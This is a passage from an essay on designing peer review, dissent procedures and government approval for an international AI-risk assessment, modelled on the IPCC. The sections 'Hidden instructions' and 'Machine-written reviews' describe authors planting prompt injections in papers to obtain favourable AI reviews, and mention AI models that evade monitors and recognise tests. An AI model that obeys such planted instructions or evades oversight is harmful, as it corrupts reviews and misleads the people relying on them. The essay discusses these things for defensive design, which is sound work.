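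Using a model to check authors' replies creates another weakness. At the 2024 NeurIPS conference, researchers offered authors a model that compared their papers with the conference's checklist of good practice. Most of those who answered a survey found it useful, but the researchers showed that authors could get a better assessment from the model by inventing justifications, without improving the paper. An author in a hurry could pass an automated check on replies in the same way, so the review editor should also read a sample of the replies that the model has passed.

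### Machine-written reviews

Many reviewers already use language models without being asked. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined about 75,800 reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference and classified 21% as entirely AI-generated. The company has an interest in finding such text, and its software can be wrong about an individual review, but even half that share would be a serious problem.

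If ten reviewers paste the same chapter into the same chatbot, the authors receive ten similar comments and may think that ten experts agree. Errors that the chatbot cannot detect may also go unnoticed. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona et al.) estimates that at least 15.8% of reviews at the 2024 ICLR conference were AI-assisted. These reviews tended to give higher scores, and receiving one raised a borderline paper's chance of acceptance by about five percentage points.

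The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning hid text in the papers they sent to reviewers. The text would cause a language model to include particular phrases in its review. The organisers caught 506 reviewers who had used language models after agreeing not to, and rejected 497 papers connected with those reviewers. The method catches only people who give the whole file to a model and do not edit out the phrases, but it gives better evidence than detection software because an honest reviewer would almost never write the phrases by chance.

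An assessment body has less power over its volunteers because it has no papers to reject. It could instead let reviewers use the model that it runs on its own computers for confidential drafts, and ask them to mark the comments the model helped write. Reviewers should also give a source or explain their reasoning for every substantive objection, so that authors can judge it on its merits whether a person or a model wrote it.

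### Hidden instructions

Authors have tried to exploit reviewers who rely on AI. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 research papers, from 14 institutions in eight countries, containing hidden instructions for AI tools to review them favourably. Some authors defended the instructions as a way to catch lazy reviewers, but catching them would not require asking for praise.

Hidden instructions in a paper can change how a model reviews it. In *Are We There Yet?*, a 2024 study of the risks of AI in peer review, Rui Ye and colleagues added such instructions to papers and raised the average score a model gave them from about 5.3 to about 8 out of 10. Newer models may resist better, but people can also write more effective instructions.

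A cited paper could contain instructions to the model that checks citations, and a review comment could contain instructions to the model that sorts comments. The body should give models only the visible text and keep reviewers' comments separate from its own instructions. The sorting model should be able to label comments but not to delete them, edit the draft or send messages. Then, even if it follows an instruction in a comment, it can at worst mislabel a comment that a person will still read.

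### Floods of comments

An open review could attract large numbers of fake comments, as public consultations have. When the US Federal Communications Commission consulted on internet regulation in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including over 7 million from one college student. Many of the fake comments used repeated text or made-up names, which made the fraud easier to detect, but a language model can now write every comment differently.

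Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, demonstrated this in 2019. He used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them through the official website. They made up more than half of the comments officials received. People who later tried to tell the generated comments from genuine ones did no better than chance. Weiss told the officials what he had done and withdrew the comments.

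In 2025 southern California's air-quality agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing rules on gas-fired heaters. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that a campaign had used an AI-assisted platform to produce them. When the agency's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to it. The agency's board narrowly rejected the rules. Nobody has shown how much the emails influenced the vote.

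An IPCC review is vulnerable because almost anyone can register as an expert. In 2010, respondents to the InterAcademy Council's questionnaire already worried that activists might try to overwhelm the review. In the example above, 100,000 generated comments would cut the share of comments that identify real errors from 1% to about 0.24%. As with fabricated papers, the extra volume would tempt authors to rely more on automated sorting.

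AI companies would have a motive to flood the review of a report on AI risk with comments, and excellent tools for doing so. A company could have its own model write 5,000 polite, well-referenced objections to a chapter and submit them under the names of a few real employees. Each objection might deserve an answer, and answering them all could take the weeks that the authors needed for everyone else's comments.

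Edwards warns that restricting who can take part could provoke accusations of secrecy. Limiting how people take part would do less damage. The body could confirm each reviewer's identity and ask every organisation to rank its ten most important objections, which the authors would promise to answer in detail. Reviewers could submit further comments, but the authors would answer those in groups. A small organisation with one serious objection would then get as much attention for it as a company with thousands.

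Authors should also ignore how many people make a point, since a review is not a vote. If 4,000 comments repeat one argument, a single published answer is enough. But one of them may contain a paper or a calculation that the others lack, and it could be missed when the comments are grouped. The model should therefore list anything new in each comment, such as a source, a number or an alleged contradiction, and a person should read that list before closing the group.

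## Handling dissent

Some disagreements remain after every round of review because people draw different conclusions from the same evidence. An assessment body must then decide how much of the disagreement to show readers, which depends partly on who disagrees. Researchers may disagree in the published literature, the assessment's authors may disagree with each other, or outsiders may object to a text that all the authors accept.

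### What the rules allow

The IPCC and the National Academies have different rules for each case.

| Who disagrees | IPCC | National Academies |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, in the literature | Authors must record valid views that do not fit the consensus | Reviewers check whether the report admits gaps and uncertainty in the evidence |
| Authors, with one another | They look for wording that all can accept, and nobody can sign a dissent | A member can publish a signed dissent in the report |
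| Outsiders, with the authors | Authors answer every review comment, and the IPCC publishes the replies | The committee answers the main comments in confidence |

The IPCC (2024) requires lead authors to record views that "cannot be reconciled with a consensus view" but are still scientifically or technically valid. A version of its procedures reprinted by the National Academies also directs authors to give the arguments for any rival view with significant support. These views appear in the chapter in the authors' joint voice, so readers cannot tell whether any of the authors hold them. Separately, IPCC principles reproduced by the Environmental Protection Agency (2016) give governments the right to have differing views recorded when they approve a report. After publication, outsiders can report mistakes under the IPCC's (2018) error protocol, but it is little help to someone who thinks the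 authors got the facts right and weighed them badly.

IPCC authors who strongly disagree can leave. Chris Landsea, a hurricane researcher, resigned from work on the 2007 report because he thought a lead author had publicly overstated the link between hurricanes and warming. In 2014 the economist Richard Tol left the team drafting the summary of the impacts report because he considered the summary alarmist. Both explained their reasons to the press because the IPCC gave them no place to do so in its reports.

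Signed dissents can show readers that a committee's estimate is a compromise and why some members reject it. Members of a National Academies committee on low doses of radiation could not agree on how cancer risk rises with dose, and their 1980 report used a curve between the two main candidates. Edward Radford, the committee's chairman, and Harald Rossi both dissented, Radford because he thought the curve underestimated the risk and Rossi because he thought it overestimated it. The academies' next report on the subject, in 1990, put the risk of solid cancers about three times as high, partly because researchers had recalculated the doses that atomic bomb survivors received.

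Signed dissents are uncommon at the academies. This may be because committees usually agree, or because members who disagree decide that a dissent is not worth the trouble. Contradicting colleagues in print can strain relationships with people a member has worked with for a year and may need help from later. A low number of dissents is consistent with both explanations, so a body that wants to know how much its members disagree has to ask them directly.

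### The West Antarctic ice sheet

If nearly all of the West Antarctic ice sheet melted, the sea would eventually rise by about 5 metres, according to the impacts volume of the IPCC (2007). *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) uses interviews and documents to reconstruct how IPCC authors dealt with this possibility in that year's physical science volume.

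The IPCC's 2001 report treated the ice sheet as stable until 2100 and gave a very uncertain upper limit for how fast it could break up after that. While the authors were writing the next report, new observations showed parts of the ice sheet losing ice quickly, which undermined the models. The authors agreed that ice might flow faster into the sea in a warmer world, but there was no agreement on how much this would matter. They decided that experts in general were too divided to support any estimate of how likely a rapid collapse was, so they gave no projection for the ice sheet for this century or later ones.

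The IPCC's 2007 report projected a sea level rise of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s, but a note to the table explained that this range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". In effect, the IPCC assumed that Greenland and Antarctica would go on losing ice at about the recent rate. The text added that faster flow might contribute another 10 to 20 cm and that the IPCC could not rule out more. The 2001 report had projected 9 to 88 cm by 2100. A reader who compared only the top figures could conclude that the worst case had improved by 29 cm, although the IPCC had become less sure how bad it could be.

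O'Reilly and colleagues think the numbers overshadowed the caveat for many readers. In a comment under Tad Pfeffer's *On straw men and Greenland* (2008), the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt wrote that the IPCC had "punted" on the worst case. Pfeffer and two colleagues had just estimated that a sea-level rise of about 80 cm by 2100 was plausible and that 2 metres was physically possible.

The IPCC's defenders, including Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the physical science group, replied that the report had openly stated the lack of consensus, according to Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate misinformation. The report had done so, but people who design sea walls need numbers, and the only numbers in the table left out the process that worried many specialists most.

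O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that the physical science authors could instead have published the competing estimates and drawn attention to the lack of consensus, though they accept that those authors may have been right not to force an agreement. The physical science volume did show the full spread of plausible values for climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles. The impacts volume gave a range for the long-term contribution of both ice sheets and stated its authors' confidence in it. O'Reilly and colleagues also found that the new data were only part of the explanation, because the IPCC had changed its writing teams and chapter structure, which made the uncertainty harder to handle.

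In *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), Judith Curry, a frequent critic of the IPCC, found no misconduct in the episode. She blamed overconfidence in the 2001 report and the 2007 authors' failure to explain why their assessment had changed. She proposed publishing every plausible scenario, including rough estimates, and stating what had changed since the previous report. Stating the changes would take almost no work and would suit an annual report on AI. If a panel drops an estimate because new evidence has made its members less certain, it should print the old estimate beside the explanation.

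### Does consensus lead to understatement?

Some of the same researchers see the ice sheet as an example of a general tendency. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Oreskes, O'Reilly and Oppenheimer argued that climate scientists "err on the side of least drama". They compared earlier projections with later observations and found that the IPCC's physical science volumes had underestimated important changes more often than overestimated them. For example, Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues reported in 2012 that the sea had risen by about 3.2 mm a year since 1993, while the IPCC's best estimate had been 2 mm. *Discerning Experts* (2019), a book by Oppenheimer, Oreskes and five colleagues, extended the argument to assessments of acid rain and the ozone layer.

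How groups find agreement is part of the proposed explanation. Suppose nine of ten authors expect the sea to rise by 20 to 60 cm, and the tenth thinks 150 cm is possible. All ten accept that 20 to 60 cm is possible, so that becomes the agreed range and the higher figure disappears. Professional culture may have the same effect, if scientists fear a false alarm more than excessive caution. Hansen (2007) recalls a lawyer asking him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions continued as usual. He could not name one on the spot, although he had sensed deep concern in private conversations and emails.

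Reporting only what everyone accepts makes a range too narrow, but it understates danger only when most of the disputed possibilities are bad ones. If the tenth author in the example had expected a rise of only 5 cm, that figure would have been left out too. With ice sheets, most of the disputed possibilities are bad, because the sea-level rise they cause could exceed the central estimate by much more than it could fall below it.

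The record is also mixed. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues found that 14 of 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007 were consistent with what happened, after allowing for differences between expected and actual emissions. The 2007 impacts report exaggerated the melting of Himalayan glaciers, and the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency found in 2010 that its summaries concentrated on harmful effects. Landsea and Tol thought their colleagues were overstating the danger. The same few people wrote the ice-sheet study, the 2013 paper and much of the book, so these are not three independent findings.

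It is also unclear whether authors feel pressed to agree. The people O'Reilly and colleagues interviewed about the ice sheet never mentioned such pressure. For *Inside the IPCC*, O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues later attended twelve author meetings and conducted more than 200 interviews. They describe an organisation that deliberately picks people with different biases and has them argue until they agree. But they also saw authors draft wording that would be politically acceptable because it looked neutral. Authors who have learned to do this may not feel it as pressure.

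Even for the ice sheet, the 2007 range may not turn out to be too low. Kopp, DeConto and colleagues (2017), in *Evolving Understanding of Antarctic Ice-Sheet Physics and Ambiguity in Probabilistic Sea-Level Projections*, found that the sea could rise much further after 2050 under high emissions if tall ice cliffs can collapse under their own weight. They also found that the ice's behaviour late in the century is hard to predict from its present retreat. A Dartmouth College study, described in SciTechDaily's *Rethinking the "Doomsday Glacier"* (2024), then concluded that the Thwaites Glacier was highly unlikely to collapse rapidly this century. The 2007 authors were probably right that they could not give a single reliable estimate, but they should not have published a range that looked complete without one.

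Many of the disputed outcomes in AI risk are catastrophes, so a text limited to what everyone accepts would probably understate the risk. A panel could also overstate it if people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to join or lead the panel. The record of climate assessments cannot settle which effect would be stronger. A panel could find out by asking members for private estimates before they start negotiating and checking whether the agreed text is more or less alarming than those estimates.

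### How the AI reports record disagreement

The International AI Safety Report describes the dispute over loss of control, a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others find them implausible, either because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. A minister can use this explanation to decide what to investigate. It would be even more useful if the report indicated how many experts hold each view.

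The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) handled the same subject differently. According to its section on AI agents, the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give systems more agency, and present oversight is inadequate. The section does not mention experts who consider such scenarios implausible. Yoshua Bengio helped lead both reports, so his opinion does not explain the difference. The evidence may have changed, since the AI Safety Report covered research published before December 2025 and the UN report appeared in July 2026. But if new evidence had refuted the sceptics' arguments, the panel could have cited it and explained which arguments had failed.

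The UN panel did show the disagreement about AI's economic effects. The forecasts in its report range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a scenario in which machines do nearly all work, output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. According to a footnote, experts disagree mostly about how labour markets will absorb AI, and much less about whether AI will advance. That footnote may be more useful to a finance ministry than the forecasts, because it identifies what the ministry should study.

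The panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement. Its report includes a disclaimer that the text represents a "broad consensus" and that members need not endorse every point. This disclaimer could apply to very different levels of agreement. Suppose the report contains 100 findings and each of the 40 members independently rejects five. The chance that all 40 accept a given finding is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. Only about 13 findings would then have unanimous support, and readers would not know which ones.

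Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel "smoothed" its differences. They want it to publish its threshold for consensus and its rules for minority positions, and to present competing views with the basis for each.

Agreed wording can also drop an idea without anyone noticing. Salvaggio objects that the UN panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it, and compares it with earlier definitions. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives" and is designed to operate with some autonomy. In 2023 the OECD dropped "human-defined" and the reference to design. The EU's AI Act restored the idea that people design the autonomy. The UN panel's definition, which describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", mentions neither objectives nor designers.

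The change could be innocent, because training data can give a system objectives that nobody defined. As Salvaggio acknowledges, the report elsewhere attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. But 40 people may reach an agreed definition by deleting everything that any of them disliked. If the panel had published the wording it rejected, with a sentence explaining why, readers could judge whether this had happened.

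The UK government's 2024 rules for the AI Safety Report let advisers who still disagree with the chair record their dissent in a footnote or appendix. The government's web page *International AI Safety Report* (2024), last updated in July 2025, still describes this option, but the 2026 report's table of contents lists no such appendix. Writers have no equivalent right, even if they know the evidence on a topic better than any adviser.

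The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) would have let the proposed advisory council amend the text and add dissenting footnotes. These footnotes would have recorded the council's objections to the experts' findings, but not disagreements among the experts.

### Working with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project brought together concerned experts and sceptics, who gave very different estimates of the probability of catastrophe. The participants spent about two months reading, debating and looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers should shift their estimates for 2100.

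Neither side moved far towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The groups were about 20 percentage points apart, and participants expected the answer to narrow that gap by only about one point on average.

The exercise was more successful at locating the disagreement. The two groups made fairly similar forecasts for 2030, so they mostly disagreed about what would happen afterwards. They were also much closer on whether AI would do severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years, where severe harm included a large fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%. An assessment could report that many sceptics expect serious trouble eventually but doubt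 that it will come soon, rather than that they think AI is safe.

The study had only 22 participants, so its results do not show how common each view is. Most of the specialists were on one side and most of the superforecasters on the other, which made differences in opinion hard to separate from differences in background. The participants also made their estimates three years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Asking them again would be cheap and would show whether the incident changed anyone's mind.

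### An AI that drafts the agreement

A Google DeepMind team led by Michael Henry Tessler tested a different approach in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free discussion can produce agreement. In the experiments, 5,734 people in Britain worked in small groups on political questions such as whether to lower the voting age.

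1. Each person privately wrote an opinion.
2. A language model wrote several possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and the system combined the predicted rankings to choose the best.
4. People rated the statement and wrote criticisms of it.
5. The system used the criticisms to produce a revised statement, and the group voted again.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and outside judges also rated them clearer and fairer. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. In an analysis of the texts, successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority. The main findings held in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the UK population. The human mediators were other participants, so the comparison does not show that the machine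 would outperform a professional mediator.

Melanie Garson, a specialist in conflict resolution at University College London, warned in the *Guardian* that some minorities may be too small to affect a group's statement even though the decision affects them most, and that the process gives people no chance to explain their feelings to those who disagree. In *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), Manon Revel and Théophile Pénigaud accept such tools for exploring opinion but warn against using them to make binding decisions or to justify outcomes after the fact.

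The system chooses the statement that it predicts people will endorse. This is useful for a question like the voting age, where the purpose is to find a policy that people accept. In a scientific assessment, however, a statement about the chance of losing control of AI is not more likely to be true because it is popular with the authors. Vague statements are also easy to endorse. An author who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 30% could both accept "AI agents may pose control risks that deserve continued attention", so that sentence would score well despite giving a government almost no information.

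Mediation is more useful when people disagree less than they think. Two authors may argue about loss of control because one means a temporary escape from a test environment and the other means a permanent takeover. Given both statements, a model could identify this difference in seconds and list the factual claims that both authors accept, so that they can spend the meeting on what they still dispute.

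AI can also improve a discussion without trying to produce agreement. Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, had a model suggest more considerate wording to people arguing online about gun control. The conversations improved, and participants' policy views did not systematically change. Improving discussion is a better goal for a chapter team than producing agreement, since any change in its members' views should come from evidence.

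A body can test whether a mediated text has clarified a disagreement or hidden it. It records each author's position privately, gives the final text to people who did not attend, and asks them to work out how many authors hold each view and why. If they do worse with the mediated text than with the authors' original statements, the mediation has hidden something. The body should run the same test on texts that people negotiate without AI, because they can be just as vague.

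### A dissent procedure

A body that assesses AI risk could combine the academies' signed dissents with the better parts of adversarial collaboration. It would need the full procedure only for its main findings, perhaps 20 in an annual report.

1. Before any discussion, each author privately records a position on the finding, with a probability where one makes sense, and the main reasons for it.
2. The review editor publishes the spread of positions to the team without names. A language model may group the reasons and point out where people use a term differently.
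3. The authors discuss the finding. Anyone may change position, and records why.
4. Those who still disagree write down what evidence would change their minds and when it might arrive.
5. Each side writes a short account of its own view for the report, and each must also accept the other side's description of it as fair.
6. The body publishes the finding with the number of authors on each side. Any author may add a signed dissent of up to 300 words, which nobody else can edit except to correct an error of fact.
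7. The next report returns to the evidence named in step 4 and records who changed position.

For a finding about loss of control, the published entry might look like this, with invented numbers.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Present oversight methods would probably fail against much more capable agents | Oversight will probably improve fast enough |
| Authors | 29 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
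| Main reason | Models increasingly recognise tests and evade monitors | Companies have fixed most weaknesses soon after outsiders found them |
| Evidence that would change their minds | Two years of independent tests in which monitors catch nearly all planted sabotage | A serious incident that monitoring missed and that developers could not fix within months |

Software can check whether the entries in step 4 are consistent with the probabilities in step 1. Suppose an author gives a catastrophe a 20% chance and a certain warning sign a 25% chance of appearing by 2030. She says she would raise her estimate to 35% if the sign appeared and lower it to 15% if it did not. Her expected future estimate is 0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 15% = 20%, which matches her present one. If she instead said she would stay at 20% without the sign, the expected estimate would be about 24%, and she would need to reconsider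 one of her answers. She may have been counting bad news as evidence while ignoring good news, and a sceptic can make the opposite mistake.

A language model should not write anyone's dissent or propose shared wording before step 1 is complete. Otherwise its draft becomes the starting point, and nobody can later tell what the authors would have thought without it.

A company that dislikes a finding could mislead readers by quoting the one author who rejected it and claiming that scientists are divided. This is harder if the report prints, beside every dissent, how many authors accepted the finding and how many rejected it. That count should leave out authors with a conflict of interest, for the same reason that they take no part in the finding. The body should also hold a dissenter's sources to the same standard as everyone else's.

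Signing a dissent can also put its author at risk, because the author may work for a government or company that wants a different answer, or may be at the start of a career. The body should publish a dissent unsigned if the review editor knows who wrote it and agrees that the risk is real. Readers will trust an unsigned dissent less, and critics may suspect that its author is hiding an interest. But if every dissent had to be signed, the authors with the most to lose would probably keep quiet, and the count of those who agreed with the finding would be too high.

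## Approving the summary with governments

After the authors have settled or recorded their disagreements, the IPCC gives its summary to governments, and any one of them can hold up any sentence. Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2013), governments approve summaries line by line, accept full reports as a whole, and "adopt" the longer part of the synthesis report section by section.

### Inside an approval session

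About fifty authors draft the summary, governments send written comments, and the authors then have roughly two weeks to revise it. According to Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, governments often receive the new draft only a day or an hour before the session opens. The chairs time its release carefully, because delegations can build detailed cases against a draft that comes early, but the session begins with complaints if it comes too late.

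A session normally lasts five days. In *Inside the IPCC*, O’Reilly and colleagues describe how it handles each passage.

1. Staff project the passage on a large screen, and the authors responsible for it explain the evidence from the podium.
2. Delegates ask questions and propose changes, which staff enter as tracked changes. Yellow marks text under discussion, green marks approved text, and purple marks text that the chair has put off until later.
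3. The authors say whether each proposal fits their chapter.
4. If the disagreement continues, the chair sends it to a contact group, led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country, or to an informal "huddle".
5. The new wording returns to the full meeting. When nobody asks to speak, the chair brings down the gavel.

A government that still objects can have its view recorded in a footnote. *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) explains that delegates rarely want their country named there and usually ask for a note in the minutes instead. In 1995 Saudi Arabia withdrew an objection when it faced being the only country named in a footnote.

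After governments approve the summary, the IPCC's rules let authors change the chapters only to make them consistent with it, and require lead authors to list the changes in writing. Critics can still portray these changes as political edits to the science. After the 1995 session, Ben Santer revised the chapter he led on human influence on the climate. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused the IPCC in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting peer review. Santer and his colleagues replied that they had followed the rules and were answering review comments. If the IPCC had published every change with its reason, readers could have judged the changes for themselves.

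### What governments can and cannot change

| Part of the text | Rule or convention | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and order | Governments can propose anything that fits the chapters | In 2022 Saudi Arabia asked seven times to add "unabated" (without carbon capture) to sentences on emissions |
| New evidence | Governments cannot add what the chapters have not assessed | The chapters are so long that delegates can often find a passage to support their wording |
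| Confidence levels | Authors decide | In 2023 the chair reminded delegates of this; in 2007 a lead author reportedly walked out after a session lowered the certainty of a finding |
| Deletions | All governments must agree on the final text | One determined objector can be enough to remove a passage |
| Full report | Governments accept it as a whole | Material deleted from a summary can stay in the chapters |

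Authors can therefore block false sentences, but they can't stop governments from deleting accurate material. Their last resort is to threaten to resign, as the authors, including the philosopher John Broome, did when governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the 2014 synthesis summary. The delegates became more cooperative and reached agreement the next day.

Many changes to a summary fall between correcting an error and conceding to a government. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *58th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-58)* (2023) records an argument over a sentence about carbon dioxide emissions since 1990. India and several other countries wanted it to add that 58% of all net emissions since 1850 came before 1990. New Zealand, the United States and Australia stressed that emissions had accelerated after 1990. The IPCC authors confirmed that both figures were accurate, and the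 summary included both.

Governments can also wear authors down. "At 4 am you just say yes," one author told O'Reilly and colleagues. The process is hardest on small delegations. The 2023 session ended two days late, after many delegates from developing countries had left because they could not change their travel plans. Of the 177 countries that had attended at least one of five synthesis approvals, 104 typically sent a single delegate, who cannot be in two contact groups at once. Hughes also found that the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions when governments approved the three main reports of the sixth cycle.

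In 2011 the IPCC considered a rule requiring chairs to set up contact groups promptly, but decided that doing so depended on good chairing. It also turned down a proposal to have governments approve the press release.

### The 2014 mitigation summary

The best-known deletions happened in Berlin in April 2014, when governments met to approve the summary on cutting emissions. The draft included charts of emissions by region and by national income. Governments were also negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and one of the hardest questions was which countries should have to do the most. The Kyoto Protocol had set emission targets only for developed countries. Grouping countries by income drew attention to middle-income countries such as China, whose emissions had grown quickly.

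Suppose that between 1990 and 2010 annual emissions stay at 20 units in rich countries, rise from 10 to 20 in middle-income countries and stay at 5 in poor ones. A chart by income shows that middle-income countries caused all the growth. A chart that separates only developed from developing countries shows the developing group rising from 15 to 25, so poor countries appear to share responsibility for the growth. A chart of total emissions since 1850 might show that rich countries have emitted far more than the others. All three charts would be accurate, but each would help a different side in the negotiations.

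The written comments show the same conflict. One objection, which Hughes places on the developed countries' side, was that developing countries had produced 48% of cumulative emissions since 1850. China asked for more on historical emissions per person. A contact group worked on the problem over three days without resolving it, and governments then removed the disputed charts and related text. Hughes counts four deleted figures, while Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, count three figures with ten panels. The section on international cooperation also shrank from 677 words to 233.

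That July, IPCC authors published the deleted figures in *Science*, along with commentaries that disagreed about what had gone wrong. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi thought governments had kept useful information from readers. They proposed giving more prominence to the chapters and technical summaries, which governments do not edit line by line. Ottmar Edenhofer, who had co-chaired the report, and Jan Minx compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators.

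Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, who had also worked on the report, called the charge of government overreach "misleadingly simple" in *Political implications of data presentation* (2014). They argued that shielding the summary from governments would make it less relevant and give up the ownership that comes with approval. According to National Geographic (2014), they wanted scientists and policymakers to talk more, and earlier, while a report was being written.

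Dubash and colleagues better explain the dispute over income groups, because no grouping was neutral. But the summary could have shown several groupings side by side, and the deletion left ministers with none. The cuts to the section on cooperation are harder to defend as a dispute over categories. Robert Stavins, who helped lead the work on that subject, wrote that some delegates had tried to suppress text that might weaken their negotiating positions. He later complained in Resources' *Understanding the IPCC* that some press coverage had turned his criticism of this one section into an attack on the whole IPCC.

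An AI panel would face the same problem with a chart of AI incidents. Most incidents would probably appear under the United States and China if the chart grouped them by the developer's home country, but they would be more spread out if it grouped them by where people were harmed. The panel should prepare both charts before governments see either.

### How much the text changes

Mach and colleagues compared the drafts and final versions of all eight summaries from the 2007 and 2014 assessments and found that every summary grew, by between 17% and 53%. The 2014 mitigation summary grew by 27% even though it lost important findings.

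Researchers counted 886 revisions to the 2014 impacts summary, the one they examined most closely. The summary's authors made 598 of these before the approval session, in response to written comments, and 288 during it. The earlier changes mostly concerned clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. Changes made during the session more often added policy-relevant material or examples, or adjusted emphasis and balance.

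Sensitive passages usually grew. In the same summary, the findings on global economic damage grew from 113 words to 259. Governments and authors deleted 47 words for every 100 added in the 2007 impacts summary and 33 in the 2014 mitigation summary, compared with 17 or fewer in each of the others. How a meeting is chaired and the mood in the room may matter as much as the subject. Governments approved and enlarged a box in the 2014 impacts summary on the goal of avoiding dangerous climate change, but deleted a similar box from the synthesis summary later that year.

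An important limit of the study is that the team classified the purposes of revisions to a summary its members knew well. One of them, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the impacts report. Someone else might see a change they labelled "emphasis" as a softened finding. The study also did not ask readers who didn't know which version came first to judge whether the final text made weaker claims than the draft.

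Interviews and observation suggest that governments obtain weaker wording. One author told O'Reilly and colleagues that he or she may have given in too much, and others described governments adding qualifier after qualifier. But governments also fail to get changes they want. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia tried to weaken the finding that human activity had "very likely" caused most recent warming, but the words stayed. In 2013 large developing countries resisted a finding that warming rises almost in line with total carbon dioxide emissions. *Changing climate change* reports that the chapter's authors had heard rumours of this opposition and prepared their chapter for it. The finding survived, and the text about it nearly doubled in length.

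Governments also have some influence before the session. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, studied written comments on the 2022 mitigation summary. Section authors accepted comments more often from the government of the country where they worked. Crippa and Bayer suspect career incentives, because authors who were government employees did not show the same favouritism. Another possible explanation is that scientists and officials in the same country may know the same research, so the officials' comments fit the chapter better. The researchers also randomly varied the commenting government's nationality in a survey experiment, and it made no difference.

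If the effect is real, it favours countries with many authors. Americans, Germans and Britons made up 34% of the authors who drafted the summaries in the last two cycles. Governments with few authors may use the approval session to seek changes that others obtained earlier. One author told O'Reilly and colleagues this about developing countries, which some richer countries accuse of talking too much.

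### Two disputes in 2022

In February 2022 governments met online to approve the summary on impacts. The draft described what would happen if warming passed 1.5°C for some decades before falling back, which scientists call "overshoot". China said there was too little evidence and objected to tying the risks so closely to 1.5°C, which it saw as favouring that target over 2°C. A contact group spent four days on the section. By the end China was the only country still objecting, and delegates discussed naming it in a footnote.

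The compromise added caveats to one paragraph, which made it harder to read. The paragraph now states that model-based studies of overshoot are limited, and it mentions 1.5°C only as an example. A footnote explains why the authors still had high confidence that some damage would be irreversible. China failed to weaken the section's main statement, which still assigns high confidence to additional severe risks above 1.5°C.

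The mitigation session a month later ended less well. A chart compared actual and needed investment in cutting emissions, with separate numbers for developed and developing countries. The United States objected to those categories, but China insisted on them. When the authors offered to remove the distinction, China refused, and the co-chair dropped the chart. "We are losing this figure potentially because of four words," he said. An edited version appeared in the longer part of the 2023 synthesis report, after the United States accepted it and recorded its objection in the minutes. Doing the same in 2022 could have saved the original chart.

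### Does approval bind governments?

The main argument for approval is that a government cannot easily disown a text it helped write. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told world leaders in 2009 that their governments had "full ownership" of its report. In Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, Field called the process "a little jewel" because scientists can test their explanations on the people who will use them.

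Approving a summary gives a government only limited ownership of the findings. In 2018 the United States joined other governments in approving the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, then had the minutes record that this did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia blocked a UN climate summit from "welcoming" the report. The American government also approved the summaries of 2021 to 2023, but in 2025 its energy department published a review disputing mainstream views of the danger from climate change. Approval makes it embarrassing for a government to reject a finding, but that embarrassment matters less to a new government that wants to break with the old one.

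Even so, negotiators at the UN climate talks seldom reopen an approved summary, which saves them from arguing about basic science every year. An AI body would gain less from approval, because there is not yet a comparable global treaty on AI that needs a shared scientific text.

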